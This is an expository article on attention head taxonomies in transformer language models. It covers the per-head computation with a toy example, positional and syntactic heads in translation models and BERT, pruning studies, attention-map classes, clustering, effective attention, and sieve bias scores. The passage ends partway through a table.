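# Attention head taxonomies and how far their categories hold

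## What an attention head computes and what a head label claims

An attention head is one of the small parallel units inside a transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models. It moves information from one position in a text to another. Its behavior develops during training rather than being programmed. Researchers have found heads in trained models that behave in recognizable ways and have named them, for example positional, syntactic, induction, name mover and retrieval heads. An attention head taxonomy is a set of such names with a rule for assigning them.

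The paper that introduced the transformer, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), already observed that individual heads "clearly learn to perform different tasks", many of them apparently related to the grammar and meaning of the sentence. Researchers have since named heads on the basis of very different kinds of evidence, so two heads with the same name may have little in common, and one head may have several names. To judge whether heads really fall into types, we first need to know what researchers claim when they name a head, and to understand that claim we need to know what a head computes.

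### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which contains the heads, and a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network works on every position separately, so only the heads can carry information between positions.

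Both parts of a layer add their results to the vector they receive rather than overwriting it, so at any depth, the vector at a position equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). After the last layer of a GPT-style model, a matrix converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary item. The model then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

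Vaswani and colleagues described multi-head attention as joining the outputs of a layer's heads end to end and multiplying the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's output by its own slice of that matrix and adding up the results. Researchers can therefore speak of the contribution of a single head, such as 10.7, which is head 7 of layer 10 when both counts start from zero.

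### The formula for one head

The residual stream vector at position $j$, written $x_j$, is a row of $d$ numbers. The head works at a smaller width, $d_h$. In the first transformer $d$ was 512 and $d_h$ was 64. To update position $i$, the head multiplies $x_i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and each visible $x_j$ by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The score of position $j$ is the dot product of the query and that position's key, divided by $\sqrt{d_h}$. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, so the weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one. The full table of these weights is the attention pattern.

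The head also multiplies each $x_j$ by a matrix $W_V$, which gives a value. It adds up the values in proportion to the weights and multiplies the sum by $W_O$, which restores the full width $d$. The result goes into the residual stream at position $i$. With layer normalization (a rescaling step) left out, and in nearly the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*:

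$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i W_Q W_K^{\top} x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

The four matrices occur only in pairs. The product $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top}$, called the QK circuit, determines which positions the head attends to. The product $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$, called the OV circuit, determines what the head writes when it attends to a position. Elhage and colleagues show how separate the two circuits are with a thought experiment on models that have attention but no feed-forward networks. They imagine running the model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns frozen. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

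The separation also limits what a head can do, because what it carries over from a token does not depend on which later token is attending. In an example from Elhage and colleagues, a single head in a one-layer model raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", so it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

### One head on five tokens

Suppose a toy model reads the text "The cat slept because it", and its residual stream has only four coordinates, which record whether a token is a noun, whether it is a pronoun, how strongly it suggests an animal, and whether it refers back to an animal. (Real coordinates don't come with such labels.) The vector for "cat" is (1, 0, 1, 0), the vector for "slept" is (0, 0, 0.5, 0), and the vector for "it" is (0, 1, 0, 0). The vectors for "The" and "because" are all zeros.

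The invented head works at width $d_h = 1$, so the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$ changes nothing. Its $W_Q$ multiplies the pronoun coordinate by 3, its $W_K$ copies the noun coordinate, its $W_V$ doubles the animal coordinate, and its $W_O$ places the result in the fourth coordinate. At the position of "it" the query is 3, and the rest follows:

| Token | Key | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
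|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 1 | 3 | 0.83 | 2 | 1.67 |
| slept | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |
| because | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| it | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

The weight on "cat" is $e^3 \approx 20.1$ divided by 24.1, the total for all five tokens. The last column sums to 1.71, so the head writes (0, 0, 0, 1.71), and the vector at "it" changes from (0, 1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0, 1.71). Both circuits are easy to read in this toy case. $W_{QK}$ is a four-by-four table with one nonzero entry, a 3 in the pronoun row and noun column. $W_{OV}$ has a single 2, in the animal row and fourth column.

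Softmax weights always sum to one, so the head must also attend to something at positions that have nothing to do with pronouns. At "because" the query is 0, so all four visible tokens get the same score and a weight of 0.25 each. The head then writes 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.75.

### Encoders, decoders and special tokens

The toy head drew only on its own position and earlier ones. This is the rule in a decoder, the kind of transformer that generates text from left to right. Vaswani and colleagues enforced this rule by setting the scores of later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. An encoder has no such mask, so "cat" could attend forward to "it". A head that attends to the next token can therefore exist in an encoder but not in a decoder.

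The first transformer, a translation system, had both an encoder, which processed the source sentence, and a decoder, which produced the translation. Each had six layers, with eight heads per attention block. This gave the model 48 heads for attention within the encoder, 48 for attention within the decoder, and 48 that let decoder positions attend to the encoder's output. Later models mostly kept one half. GPT models are decoders, while BERT, a general-purpose model for language tasks (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), is an encoder. Its smaller version, BERT-base, has 144 heads, in 12 layers of 12. So does GPT-2 small, the decoder in which researchers have traced many head roles.

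The two kinds of model also have different training tasks. A decoder learns to predict the next token. An encoder already has access to that token, so Devlin and colleagues instead chose 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of them with a mask token, and trained BERT to recover the originals. They also gave BERT pairs of passages and trained it to predict whether the second followed the first in the source text. For this task, they used a separator token, SEP, to mark where one passage ends, and a classification token, CLS, at the front of every input to provide a fixed position for the prediction.

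Next-token prediction requires neither. The first GPT model received such tokens only at fine-tuning, the later training on a particular task, whereas BERT learned them from the start. A head type defined by attention to SEP therefore has no direct counterpart in GPT-2 small. Partly for such reasons, the literatures on BERT and GPT-style models have diverged. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of head types, covers only decoders and calls many BERT-era conclusions outdated.

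### Ways of testing a head

A researcher can read off the attention pattern whenever the model runs, but has to intervene to find out whether a head matters. Ablation replaces the head's output, such as the 1.71 at "it" in the toy sentence, with 0 (zero ablation) or with the head's average output over many prompts (mean ablation). Activation patching replaces it with the same head's output on another prompt, to see how the prediction changes.

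Ferrando and colleagues treat all of these as one kind of intervention with different sources for the replacement, while Zheng and colleagues use "ablation" only for removing the component entirely. The choice of replacement matters because replacing a head's output with zero may put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and the resulting damage is then weak evidence about the head.

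Two other methods study a head without changing the model's computation. Direct logit attribution multiplies the head's output by the model's final matrix, the unembedding, to show which tokens' logits the head directly raises or lowers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few interpretable directions, called features, which researchers can use to describe what a head reads or writes.

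### Four claims behind one name

Calling the toy head a "pronoun head" could be a claim about where it attends, what it writes, what the model loses without it, or how it works inside. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the toy head shows how easily one can be true while another is false.

Where the head attends is the easiest to establish. From "it", the head puts 83% of its attention weight on "cat". In a second sentence, "The storm ended because it", the head also puts 83% on "storm". When plotted, the two patterns look like those of a head that links pronouns to the nouns they stand for.

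The head's attention pattern does not show what the head writes. If "storm" has the vector (1, 0, 0, 0) and "ended" has all zeros, every value in the second sentence is 0, so the head writes nothing. In the first sentence, it writes only that the noun names an animal, so replacing "cat" with "dog" would not change the output. Ferrando and colleagues point out more generally that attention weights leave out the size of the vectors they multiply, and *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) describes the QK half of a head as already legible and the OV half as opaque.

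The boundary of a head type can also be unclear when researchers measure what real heads write. In "copying", attending to a token raises that token's probability. Elhage and colleagues tested for this by checking whether the eigenvalues of a head's OV circuit were mostly positive, and by that measure 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads. They added that "copying" could be defined in many slightly different ways, and that a matrix with only positive eigenvalues may still lower the probability of some of the tokens it supposedly copies.

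Now suppose a second head writes 1.5 into the same fourth coordinate, and a later layer responds to any value above 1. Removing either head alone leaves the prediction unchanged, but removing both makes the model fail. Ferrando and colleagues cite similar results in trained models. In early studies, removing a large share of the heads did little harm, and in later ones, other components made up for a missing head, an effect known as self-repair. A small drop in performance after removing a head is therefore weak evidence that the head does nothing. A large drop can show that a head is important without showing what it is for, since ablation mainly tests whether a component is necessary, as Kadem and Zheng (2026) note in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*.

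Heads can produce the same attention weights through different computations. A head with the rule "attend three positions back" could match the toy head's weights at "it" in both sentences. Adding one word distinguishes the two rules. In "The cat slept soundly because it", the toy head still favors "cat", while the positional head moves to "slept". Reading $W_{QK}$ would also show which rule a head follows in the toy model. In a real model, that would still leave open how the noun signal got into the residual stream, since it may come from the token itself or from an earlier head. Induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text, depend on an earlier head in this way.

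Researchers define head types in two ways. A behavioral definition is based on what the head does on chosen inputs, and usually requires a score above a threshold. A mechanistic definition is based on how the head's weights and its links to other heads produce that behavior.

### What a strict taxonomy requires

A strict taxonomy needs a single criterion for sorting heads, classes that exclude one another, and a class for every head. Each requirement is hard to meet. If "positional" describes where a head attends and "copying" describes what it writes, the labels use different criteria, and a head can be both. Polysemantic heads perform unrelated roles on different inputs, so they don't fit exclusive classes. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) sorts 26 heads of GPT-2 small into seven classes by their role in one task. This leaves 118 heads without a class,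 which is fine for an account of one task but means the scheme is not a taxonomy of the model. An "other" class would cover the remaining heads, but it would show only that they don't fit the existing classes.

A multi-label description lets a head have several labels or none. A graded description gives each head a score for each role, so the toy head might score high on attending from pronouns to nouns and near zero on copying. Both fit untidy data better than a strict taxonomy does, but they assert less. Putting a head in one class of a strict taxonomy rules out all the others, so a single well-chosen test can prove the placement wrong, whereas a high score for one role doesn't rule out a high score for any other.

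## Types read from attention patterns in translation models and BERT

The first catalogues of head types came from attention patterns, the easiest part of a head to inspect. The earliest attempts looked for whole dependency trees, which link every word of a sentence except one to a parent word, for example an object to its verb. In 2018 Raganato and Tiedemann extracted such a tree from each head of a translation encoder. According to Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, the best trees were not significantly better than a baseline that links each word to its neighbor. In 2019 several groups checked only whether each head did one thing reliably, such as linking objects to verbs.

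### Positional, syntactic and rare-word heads

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) trained models to translate English into Russian, German and French. The models had the original transformer design, with 48 heads in the encoder. Most of the training text came from WMT, a yearly translation competition, but they also trained an English-Russian model on subtitles.

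Voita and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to choose which heads to examine closely. This method starts from the logit of the predicted word and distributes it backward, layer by layer, among the units that contributed to it. In each layer, a few heads received far more relevance than the others. They looked at the attention maps of these heads and saw three behaviors.

They called a head positional if its largest attention weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice, that position was always the previous or next token. They called a head syntactic if it found the other word in a grammatical relation at least 10% more often than a baseline that always guesses the most common relative position for that relation. An automatic parser supplied the relations, so the reference answers contained some errors.

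The baseline is needed because English word order makes many relations easy to guess. An adjective usually comes right before its noun, so always guessing the next word was correct for 72% of adjectives in the WMT text and 80% in the subtitles. The best heads scored between 74% and 82%. The margin was much larger for objects, where one head in the subtitle model found the verb 84% of the time, against a baseline of 46%.

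The 10% rule is ambiguous. For adverbs, Voita and colleagues reported four scores, one for each direction of attention in each of the two Russian models, and the best heads beat the baseline by 2 to 9 percentage points. None of these heads counts as syntactic if "10% higher" means ten percentage points, but three of the four do if it means a tenth more than the baseline.

The scores also depended on the training text. The best head found a verb's subject 77% of the time in the subtitle model but only 45% in the WMT model, where the baseline was 35%. Voita and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that grammatical person was the reason. More than half of the subjects in the subtitles are in the first or second person, compared with about 9% in the WMT text, so attending to the subject would be more useful for choosing the verb form in subtitles.

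The third type, the rare-word head, appeared once in every model, always in the first layer, where it was by far the most relevant head. In subtitle sentences containing at least one word outside the 500 most frequent, it put its largest weight on the rarest token 66% of the time. Relevant heads mostly concentrated their attention on a single token, but this one spread its attention widely, so a search for heads with sharp attention patterns would have missed it.

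*Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019), another translation study, replaced the softmax with a function that can set attention weights to exactly zero and let training decide how sparse each head becomes. The resulting heads included nearly deterministic positional heads and a new type, a "subword joining head", which connects the pieces of a split word. Because the study changed the attention formula, these results do not establish that ordinary transformers contain such a head.

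### What pruning showed about the named heads

The named types covered only some of the 48 heads. The others might have had roles that were hard to recognize, or they might have been unnecessary. To find out, Voita and colleagues multiplied the output of each head $i$ by a gate $g_i$ and continued training with a penalty for open gates. The number of open gates is not differentiable, so they made each gate a random variable between 0 and 1 that could take either end value exactly, and penalized the probability that it was not zero:

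$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_i P(g_i \neq 0)$$

A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. Nearly every gate ended up fully open or fully closed, so the researchers could delete the closed heads at the end. They kept the decoder's weights fixed so that it could not take over the functions of the deleted encoder heads.

Removing heads hardly changed translation quality. The researchers measured it with BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. The full Russian models scored about 30. The WMT model lost 0.15 points after 38 of its 48 encoder heads were removed. The subtitle model, which translated much shorter sentences, lost 0.25 points with only four heads left. A subtitle model with 17 heads still had every role the researchers had identified, so they concluded that the specialized heads matter most.

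The experiment leaves some doubt about that conclusion, because the encoder kept learning while it lost heads. When very few heads were left, some took on several roles, and positional heads began to track syntax as well. The result shows that a translation encoder can manage with a handful of specialized heads, but the deleted heads may still have contributed to the original model.

In the same month, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) published *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, a study of pruning without retraining. They zeroed one head at a time in a larger English–French model with 96 encoder heads. Only eight removals changed the BLEU score significantly, and four of those raised it. The model was much less robust when they removed many heads at once. They could still remove about 20% of its heads without a noticeable loss, and about 40% in a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether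 one sentence follows from another.

Michel and colleagues removed all but a fifth of the encoder's heads without retraining, and the BLEU score fell about six points, to around 30. Voita and colleagues kept about the same share in their WMT model but retrained it, and lost 0.15 BLEU. The models and language pairs differ, but a gap this large suggests that the remaining heads learned during retraining to make up for the missing ones.

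Encoder-decoder attention heads were harder to replace. BLEU fell by 13.56 points when Michel and colleagues left only one head in the last encoder-decoder attention layer. The catalogues of this period contain little about these heads because most describe encoder self-attention.

### Syntactic heads in BERT

BERT learned from plain text, without translations. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran BERT-base on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia and measured all 144 heads. On average, four heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five did so on the next token. Some heads in the lower layers spread their attention so widely that no single word received more than about 10%, so their output is close to an average of the whole passage.

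The syntax test used newspaper sentences that linguists had parsed by hand. Each head was treated as a classifier that links a word to whichever other word it attends to most. No head was good at parsing in general. The best one found 34.5% of all links, against 26.3% for a baseline that always picks the next word. However, some heads were very accurate for single relations.

Htut and colleagues ran a similar test on BERT-large, which has 384 heads, and on RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was trained longer on more data. They used a different set of parsed sentences and ignored the direction of the links. The table gives the best head's accuracy in percent for each relation. The three columns after the relation come from Clark and colleagues, and the last three from Htut and colleagues. Clark and colleagues count layers and heads from one, so their head 8-10 is head 7.9 counting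 from zero.

| Relation | BERT-base head | Accuracy | Position baseline | BERT-large | RoBERTa | Position baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 | 96.3 | 74.4 | 56.7 |
| Object and verb | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 | 86.4 | 69.3 | 40.5 |
| Auxiliary and verb | 4-10 | 81.1 | 71.5 | 81.0 | 75.7 | 55.5 |
| Adjective and noun | 4-10 | 75.6 | 68.3 | 84.0 | 79.3 | 78.7 |
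| Subject and verb | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 | 60.7 | 50.2 | 40.4 |
| Adverb and modified word | 7-6 | 48.8 | 40.2 | 62.6 | 58.5 | 57.6 |

The object and determiner heads are the best evidence for syntactic types, because they beat the baseline by a wide margin in two sizes of BERT. The evidence for adjectives and adverbs is weak. RoBERTa's best head for adjectives is less than one point better than guessing by position. RoBERTa also scores well below BERT on determiners and objects, although it has the same architecture and does better on many language tasks. A model can evidently handle grammar well without one very accurate head for each relation.

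The same head is sometimes the best at several relations. Head 4-10 is the best at linking adjectives to nouns, nouns to the nouns they modify, and both auxiliaries and passive auxiliaries to verbs. The next word is the best guess by position for all four relations, but 4-10 does more than attend to the next word. It scores 82.5% on passive auxiliaries, where always guessing the next word scores only 40.5%. "Adjective head", "auxiliary head" and "next-token head" would each describe part of what it does.

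Htut and colleagues built the best complete syntax tree they could from each BERT head's attention weights. Even when the method was given the correct root word, the trees were only slightly better than a baseline that links neighboring words. They concluded that some heads specialize in particular syntactic relations, but that no single head is good at parsing in general.

Heads did much better in combination. When Clark and colleagues trained a small parser on the attention weights of all heads together, it found 61% of the links, and 77% when it also received word vectors. With word vectors and a BERT whose other weights were random, the same parser found only 30%. Much of BERT's grammar is therefore spread across heads, and a list of the best head for each relation omits it.

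Clark and colleagues also found a head that links mentions of the same person or thing. It attended most to a correct earlier mention for 65% of the mentions they tested, while a system of hand-written rules picked a correct one for 69%.

### Five classes of attention map

In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) started from attention maps rather than from a list of relations, as searches for syntactic heads do. They plotted maps from BERT-base after fine-tuning it on tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and saw the same few shapes repeatedly.

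Kovaleva et al. (2019) sorted about 400 of BERT's attention maps by hand into five classes. A vertical map has vertical stripes, which mostly show attention to the special tokens CLS and SEP. A diagonal map shows attention to the previous or next token, and a vertical-and-diagonal map combines the two patterns. A block map shows tokens attending within their own sentence when the input has two sentences. All other maps were classed as heterogeneous.

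Kovaleva and colleagues point out that this last class, heterogeneous, makes their list exhaustive, since it takes every map that doesn't fit the others. They trained an image classifier on the labeled maps, reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.86, and applied the classifier to new inputs. The heterogeneous share ranged from 32% of maps on a paraphrase task to 61% on a task about duplicate questions, where most maps were therefore classified only by their failure to fit the other classes.

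They treated this share as an upper bound on the heads that could capture linguistic structure, since the other classes seemed to come from adjacency and special tokens. The bound is doubtful because heads in those classes could also capture linguistic structure. When they searched for heads that link verbs to subjects, or nouns to pronouns, the candidates had diagonal maps, because these words are often adjacent in English. Linguistic heads could also be in the vertical class. In BERT's object head, 8-10, objects attend to their verbs, but Clark and colleagues found that most words other than nouns attend to SEP, so its map may well show a vertical stripe with the syntactic links as a few dots beside it.

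Kovaleva and colleagues also tested whether a head with a recognizable linguistic pattern was useful. They collected 473 short sentences with annotated semantic roles, such as the person who feels an emotion and the word that expresses it. Two of the 144 heads gave these links unusually high weights. Disabling either head did not lower accuracy on any GLUE task, so a head can have a clear linguistic pattern without being necessary for the fine-tuned model's accuracy.

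The classifier sorts attention maps, each of which shows one head on one input. The same head may therefore fall into different classes on different inputs, so the percentages do not directly measure how many heads are of each type.

### One behavior under several names

By 2020, attention to neighboring tokens had appeared in all of these catalogues under different names. Guan, Leng and Li (2020), in *How Far Does BERT Look At*, kept the word "diagonal" but defined it by distance, and described what such heads collect as local information. Other researchers speak of local heads. The definitions differ more than the names suggest:

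| Study | Name | What the head or map must do |
|---|---|---|
| Voita and colleagues | Positional | Put its largest weight on the same relative position at least 90% of the time |
| Clark and colleagues | Attends to previous or next token | Put more than 50% of its attention there on average |
| Kovaleva and colleagues | Diagonal | Resemble maps that people labeled as diagonal |
| Guan and colleagues | Diagonal | Fall into a cluster with high weights at short distances |

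The first two rules can classify the same head differently, as two hypothetical heads show. One head always gives 30% of its attention to the previous token and spreads the rest thinly. It is positional by the first rule, because the previous token always gets the largest weight, but it fails the second. The other head gives the previous token all of its attention for 60% of tokens and none for the other 40%. Its average attention to the previous token is 60%, so it passes the second rule, but it fails the first.

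The last two rules are even looser. A head that alternates between the previous and the next token has no fixed offset, so it cannot be positional, but its attention map would show a clear diagonal.

### How many clusters there are

Guan and colleagues wanted to classify heads automatically instead of labeling them by hand. They took a BERT-large model fine-tuned to answer questions and computed 21 averages over 1,000 texts for each of its 384 heads. Sixteen of the averages measured attention to tokens at different distances, and the other five measured attention to the token itself, CLS, SEP, commas and periods. They then grouped the heads with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of groups and puts each point in the group whose average is nearest.

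Clustering the heads into four groups produced dense heads, which spread their attention over long distances, diagonal heads, vertical heads, and a mixed group of dense-and-vertical heads. The assignments were stable, with about 96% of the heads landing in the same group every time across ten repeat runs on random halves of the data.

However, the clustering was also stable with three groups and with five. The researchers kept four partly because a two-dimensional plot of the heads seemed to show four clumps, and partly because people could interpret four groups but could not tell the patterns apart with three or five. This is a reasonable way to choose a description, but weak evidence that BERT has four types of head. K-means produces as many groups as the user asks for, even when the points form a continuous cloud. The mixed group, the largest with 34% of heads, suggests that at least some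 of the boundaries run through such a cloud.

The four clusters also divide the heads differently from the five hand-labeled classes. Block and heterogeneous maps have no cluster of their own. Both schemes include a mixed type, but the mixed class of Kovaleva and colleagues combines vertical and diagonal patterns, while the mixed cluster combines vertical and dense ones.

Guan and colleagues then tested the clusters by removing them one at a time, without retraining. The full model answered 82.9% of the questions correctly. Without its diagonal heads, which attend to neighboring tokens, it answered 4.6% correctly, and without its vertical heads, 81.4%. There were about twice as many diagonal heads as vertical ones, but that difference is too small to account for the gap in accuracy. The result agrees with the translation experiments, in which positional heads were among the most relevant.

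### Leaving out attention that has no effect

All of these schemes sort raw attention weights, and some of that weight cannot affect the output. In BERT, the value vectors that go into a head's weighted sum have 64 coordinates. If a text has more than 64 tokens, the value vectors are linearly dependent, so there are ways to shift attention between tokens that leave the sum exactly as it was. Brunner and colleagues used this fact in 2020 to split the attention matrix $A$ into two parts:

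$$A = A^{\parallel} + A^{\perp}, \qquad A^{\parallel}V = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad AV = A^{\perp}V$$

Here $V$ contains the value vectors, one per row. They called $A^{\perp}$ effective attention.

In the toy pronoun head, only "cat" and "slept" have nonzero values (2 and 1). At "it", the head gives "cat" a weight of 0.83 and "slept" a weight of 0.04. After the split, the effective weights are 0.684 for "cat", 0.342 for "slept" and 0 for the rest. The output stays the same, since 0.684 × 2 + 0.342 × 1 = 1.71.

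Tokens with a value of zero lose all their weight. But the weight on "slept" rises from 0.04 to 0.34, even though "slept" contributed almost nothing to the original sum. Effective attention removes the part of the weights that cannot affect the output, which can also shift weight among the remaining tokens or make some weights negative.

In *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, Sun and Marasović (2021) reran the five-class classifier on the same heads, changing only the measure of attention, to effective attention. On RTE, a task about whether one text follows from another, the share of vertical maps fell from 27.9% to 11.5%, and the vertical-and-diagonal share from 15.2% to 2.8%. Block maps rose from 4.5% to 32.6%, while the heterogeneous share changed little.

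These numbers depend on a classifier trained on ordinary maps, so it may misjudge the new ones. It also gave a strange result on ordinary maps from SST-2, a task that asks whether a single sentence is positive or negative. It assigned 38.5% of them to the block class, which was supposed to describe attention within one of two sentences.

### Tracing attention back to the input words

Effective attention still describes links between positions inside the model. By the middle layers, the vector at each position contains information from many words, so a head that attends to the position of "cat" does not necessarily retrieve information about that word.

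Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, measured how much this matters. For the output $o_j$ of a head at position $j$, they calculated how strongly it responds to a small change in each original input vector $e_i$, and divided by the total over all inputs:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\lVert \partial o_j / \partial e_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial o_j / \partial e_k \rVert}$$

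They used 1,800 inputs of at most 64 tokens, so the redundancy that effective attention removes could not distort the comparison. As a check, they first measured responses to the vectors that enter the head directly. For 90% of the heads, these responses had correlations above 0.85 with the attention weights. But for responses to the original words, the correlation was below 0.5 for most heads after four layers, and the median was below 0.25 in the last four layers.

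They also compared example maps from the five classes. Vertical and diagonal patterns faded and came to resemble heterogeneous ones, though nearby words still contributed the most. Block patterns remained visible only up to about layer 4, which suggests that BERT first collects information within each sentence and later mixes it across sentences.

A "previous-token head" in a late layer attends to the previous position, but the vector there describes much of the text, not just the previous word. In early layers the difference is small, so the label can be taken more literally.

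### Attention to SEP as a no-op

Clark and colleagues found that more than half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 went to SEP, a separator token with no meaning of its own. In a 128-token passage with two SEPs, an even spread would give the two together about 1.6%.

Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to SEP is a no-op, something a head does when its role doesn't apply. The head still has to put its weight somewhere, as the toy head did at "because". The object head fits this idea, since words that are not nouns mostly attend to SEP in that head. If SEP instead collected a summary of the passage for other heads to use, we would expect heads at the SEP position to attend to the whole passage, but more than 90% of their attention went to the SEP tokens.

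"What Does BERT Look At?" tested whether attention to the SEP token is a no-op, used when a head's usual function does not apply, by measuring how much a small change in each attention weight would affect BERT's training loss. From layer 5 on, where attention to SEP becomes high, small changes in that attention would barely affect the loss. This supports the no-op reading, although the test does not show what a large change would do.

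The ablations by Guan and colleagues provide such a test. Deleting all vertical heads, which attend mainly to special tokens and punctuation, reduced accuracy by less than 1.5 points. Forcing the same heads to attend evenly to every token reduced accuracy to 53.2%. If these heads contribute little to the output when they attend to special tokens, deleting them should do little harm, while making them add an unwanted average of the whole text should do a lot. Guan and colleagues did not draw this conclusion, and their vertical heads also attend to tokens other than SEP.

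Kobayashi and colleagues found further support in 2020 by multiplying each attention weight by the size of the vector it applies to, as in the last column of the toy head's table. According to Sun and Marasović, this showed that SEP contributes little despite its high weights. Their own results for effective attention agree on SEP but not on CLS. The contribution of CLS was small by Kobayashi's measure, but effective attention to CLS was about as high as ordinary attention.

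Pascual and colleagues concluded instead that SEP does store general context, because when they traced vertical heads back to the input, the contributions came from all over the text. Their measure cannot show which reading is right, because it divides by the total response, so the contributions sum to one even for a head that writes almost nothing. Both findings can be true if the vector at SEP contains some context but most heads that attend there write very little of it. The no-op reading is better supported as an account of how much these heads write, but it doesn't mean that SEP contains no context.

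### Which heads survive pruning

If the heterogeneous class contains the heads BERT uses to process linguistic information, those heads should be among the last pruned. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) tested this in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, a study of the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains small subnetworks that can match its performance when trained alone.

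They fine-tuned BERT-base on nine GLUE tasks, five times each with different random starting values for the final layer. Each time, they removed heads and feed-forward networks for as long as the model kept 90% of its performance. They then examined the "super-survivors", which remained in all five runs of a task. The correlation between being a super-survivor and having heterogeneous attention was 0.015, or 0.025 when they weighted attention by the size of the vectors. Many of the surviving heads were diagonal.

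The five runs agreed only weakly on which heads to keep, scoring between 0.15 and 0.32 depending on the task, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. At each pruning step, most heads had low importance scores, and removing any of them would have worked about equally well.

The result of Prasanna and colleagues can be reconciled with Voita and colleagues' finding that interpretable heads survive pruning, because the two studies tested different groups of heads. The translation study assigned a head a role if it passed a test for that role, while the heterogeneous class contains the heads that don't match any of four shapes. That class could contain important syntactic heads along with many useless ones, and the correlation would still be close to zero. The result is therefore weak evidence about syntactic heads, but it does show that the heterogeneous label doesn't predict which heads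 BERT needs.

### What later work kept and dropped

The positional category has lasted the longest. Positional heads appear in translation models and BERT under every method described here, and in GPT-style models, induction heads depend on an earlier previous-token head. The 2024 survey by Zheng and colleagues reuses several of the early types for decoders. Comparing syntactic heads with a guess based on position is also worth keeping, because without it most of the adjective and adverb heads would look more impressive than they are.

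Researchers reused the five shapes for a shorter period, about two years, mostly to show how they changed under a different measure. Their meaning also shifted. Kovaleva and colleagues defined block maps by attention within one of two sentences, whereas Prasanna and colleagues described them as uniform attention over a sentence. The vertical class was tied to CLS and SEP, so researchers could not apply it directly to GPT-style models.

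Later researchers also stopped picking the single best head for each role. That method hides the fact that heads such as 4-10 rank first for several roles at once, and it doesn't show whether the second-best head is nearly as good. Statistical tests that score every head for every role, and allow one head to have several, were a direct response to these problems.

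## Statistical tests that let one head hold several roles

In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) criticized earlier work on BERT for lacking a common score across roles. Voita and colleagues had one rule for positional heads and another for syntactic heads, and Kovaleva and colleagues used an image classifier, so nobody could say whether a head was more positional than syntactic. Pande and colleagues also objected that researchers averaged scores over many sentences without checking how much the scores varied. They plotted the scores of one head whose average was above their threshold only because of a few very high values.

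One proposed method uses the same score for every role and runs a separate significance test for each pair of head and role, so a head can have several roles or none.

### The sieve bias score

For a given token and role, the attention sieve is the set of tokens that a head with that role should attend to. The local sieve contains the tokens at most two positions away, including the token itself, so it usually has five members. The delimiter sieve contains CLS and SEP. The block sieve contains the tokens in the same sentence, and the syntactic sieve contains the words that a parser links to the current one.

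The sieve bias score divides the head's average attention to tokens in the sieve by its average attention to all tokens. For token $t$ in input $I$, with sieve $S$:

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_{t' \in S} a_{tt'} \,/\, |S|}{\sum_{t' \in I} a_{tt'} \,/\, |I|} = \frac{w\,|I|}{|S|}$$

The second form follows because attention weights sum to one, so the denominator is $1/|I|$. The term $w$ is the share of attention that falls on the sieve. A head that spreads its attention evenly has $w = |S|/|I|$ and scores 1 for every role.

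Pande and colleagues required an average score above 3. The table shows how this threshold applies to a head that puts 40% of its attention on the sieve when the input is a single sentence, which has one CLS and one SEP.

| Sieve | Input length | Score at 40% | Share needed for a score of 3 | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local (5 tokens) | 20 | 1.6 | 75% | 4 |
| Local (5 tokens) | 100 | 8 | 15% | 20 |
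| Delimiter (2 tokens) | 20 | 4 | 30% | 10 |
| Delimiter (2 tokens) | 100 | 20 | 6% | 50 |

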